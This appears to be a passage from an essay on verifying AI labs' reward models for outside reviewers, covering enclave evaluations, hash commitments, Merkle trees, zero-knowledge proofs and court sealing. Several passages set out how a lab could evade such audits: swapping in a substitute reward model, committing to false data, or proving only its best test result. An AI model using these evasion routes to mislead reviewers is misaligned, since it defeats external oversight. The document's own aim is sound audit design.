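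Google announced the first trial with real secrets in August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts about subjects such as weapons and self-harm, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it on its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the model's weights and Google never saw the prompts or the responses.

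Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge the trial's limits. AVERI accepted that it couldn't check all of Google's code, because some of it was proprietary and rewriting it to allow a full check would have been too much work. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against the user, but here the cloud company also owned the model under test. A regulator testing Google's reward model should use another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did with Microsoft's.

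Model size is another limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models need many GPUs, and the team has not yet tried that. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the technique would need to become significantly more efficient before it could work for frontier models. Reward models can be much smaller than the policies they train. One the size of InstructGPT's, with 6 billion parameters, takes up about 12 gigabytes at the usual precision and would fit easily on one such GPU. If the policy grades its own answers, as DeepSeek's does, the whole policy would have to fit.

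Approved code also works only for questions that someone thinks to ask. Mock records would not have contained goblins, so a reviewer who never saw the real records would have had no reason to search for goblins.

### Fixing the evidence in advance

An enclave can prove which software ran, but not whether the lab uploaded the reward model it used in training or a better-behaved substitute. A cryptographic commitment makes a late substitution detectable. When training begins, the lab runs the reward model's file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and publishes the string. Hash functions of this kind are designed so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. Adding a secret random number to the file before hashing keeps outsiders from confirming guesses about its contents. Later, the reviewer can have the enclave hash the uploaded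 file and compare the result with the published string.

A lab can commit to a dataset with a single hash and still reveal one record at a time. It hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, which it gives to the reviewer. For 80,000 preference pairs, this structure, called a Merkle tree, needs 17 levels. To prove that a particular preference pair was in the committed data, the lab reveals it along with 17 other hashes, which total about half a kilobyte. The reviewer can therefore choose 300 records at random after the lab has committed, and the lab can't alter them before revealing them.

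Hashing the data takes little compute, but a commitment can't establish that the data were true or that the lab trained on them. A lab that planned to deceive reviewers could commit to a false set. It would have to do so before knowing what they would ask, and keep the false set consistent with its logs, its contractors' records and its employees' memories.

### Proving a score without showing the model

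A lab can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed reward model gave a published score to a stated answer. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the score reveals. In principle, a regulator could verify a whole set of probes this way without visiting the lab or trusting a chip maker.

The computation needed to produce proofs has been the main obstacle. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving one pass through the largest GPT-2 it tested took 526 seconds on ordinary processors, with an input of only 16 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof for Llama-2-7B and about two seconds to check it. The largest model in these papers is a 70-billion-parameter Llama in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which reports a single run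 with proofs that cover only a sample of the model's layers.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token on a 13-billion-parameter model, while the newer FlashProve took 0.56 on better hardware. At FlashProve's rate, proving one score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model would take about 3.4 seconds for a prompt and answer totaling 1,000 tokens. A test with 1,000 matched pairs would take just under two hours on one GPU, compared with about four days at zkLLM's rate. The same test on a 70-billion-parameter reward model would take about 22 hours with FlashProve. These estimates are rough because FlashProve's figure comes from a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, but a modest test looks feasible. Graders would require more computation, since the proof would also have to cover the reasoning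 they write.

Some of the new systems don't check what a reviewer needs checked. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is meant to let customers check that a company ran the model it advertised. The proof covers a random sample of the computation, and at the default setting a company could skip almost half of the work in part of the model and still pass. Reducing that to a tenth would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. Song also says that the system doesn't catch small changes to the output by a company that has done all the work. That is a sensible compromise for a customer worried about getting a cheaper model, but a reviewer comparing two scores that differ by 0.2 needs both to be exact. *Sable* proves exact results but doesn't yet hide the weights.

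Proving how a lab trained its reward model is harder still. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update took 249 seconds. At that rate, proving 10,000 such steps would take 29 days. That excludes the commitments, which took longer than the proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has "proof of training" in its title, but it proves that committed weights give a claimed result on stated text, not how the lab produced those weights.

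A proof can't show that the lab ran the right test. A lab could prove that its reward model has no preference for long answers and say nothing about flattery. It could also run many tests and prove only the best result. Trask, Messing and colleagues mention research showing that one lab tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published the top score. If 27 models each had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors on a 400-question test, the best of them would typically score nearly 75%, and a proof of that score would be valid. The reviewer should therefore choose the test, and do so only after the lab has committed to the model.

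### Matching the method to the question

The table gives the least exposing method that would still answer each question.

| Question | Method | What leaves the lab |
|---|---|---|
| What did the lab tell labelers and graders? | Confidential copies of the instructions and rubrics | The documents |
| How did it combine its signals? | A list of signals and weights, checked against the reward code in a secure room | The list and the reviewer's notes |
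| Are the provenance records true? | A random sample of committed records, read in a secure room with names removed | Notes |
| Did training reward a known feature? | Approved code run on all saved answers | Counts and averages |
| Does the reward model favor flattery? | A limited number of scores, in an enclave if the probes are secret | Average scores |
| Do any long, bad answers score well? | A gradient search on the lab's machines | The answers it finds |
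| Has the lab replaced the reward model? | A commitment from the time of training | A short string |
| Is a published test result genuine? | A zero-knowledge proof, if the public must be able to check it | The result and the proof |
| What has nobody thought to ask? | Free searching in person on the lab's machines | Notes, and excerpts on request |

The last row is the hardest to replace with software, and it exposes the most because reviewers leave with whatever they remember. For most of the other rows, a lab that refuses access because of trade secrets should have to explain why the method in the table would not protect those secrets.

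### When secrecy hides a bad result

Reviewers reply that a lab can use the same arguments to hide a finding it dislikes. An outsider can't easily tell whether a claim of secrecy is honest, because checking it requires seeing the secret. Judges can inspect the material, and they have not always agreed with the labs. In July 2025 a judge refused to seal court filings that OpenAI said contained "highly sensitive technological markers that pose data security threats", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025).

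*AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, describes another case, in which a court ordered OpenAI to produce a complete training dataset but agreed to seal its size and technical specifications. The court also required a new security plan before the handover. This let the judge protect the details that mattered to competitors without withholding the evidence. A regulator could do the same, and European law already lets the Commission demand a justification for each document.

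When a lab redacts a finished report, it knows what the reviewers found and may be tempted to call the worst parts confidential. With an enclave, the lab approves the program before anyone knows the result, which can then go straight to the reviewer. If the program returns only a count, the lab has already agreed that a count reveals no secrets, so it can't easily claim otherwise if the count is embarrassing.

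The lab could still refuse to approve the program, so each refusal should be recorded with the exact question and the reason, and someone outside the lab should decide whether the reason is good enough. For example, if a lab approves a program that counts answers with numbered lists but rejects one that counts answers that deceive the user, it would have trouble blaming trade secrets, because both programs reveal the same kind of number.
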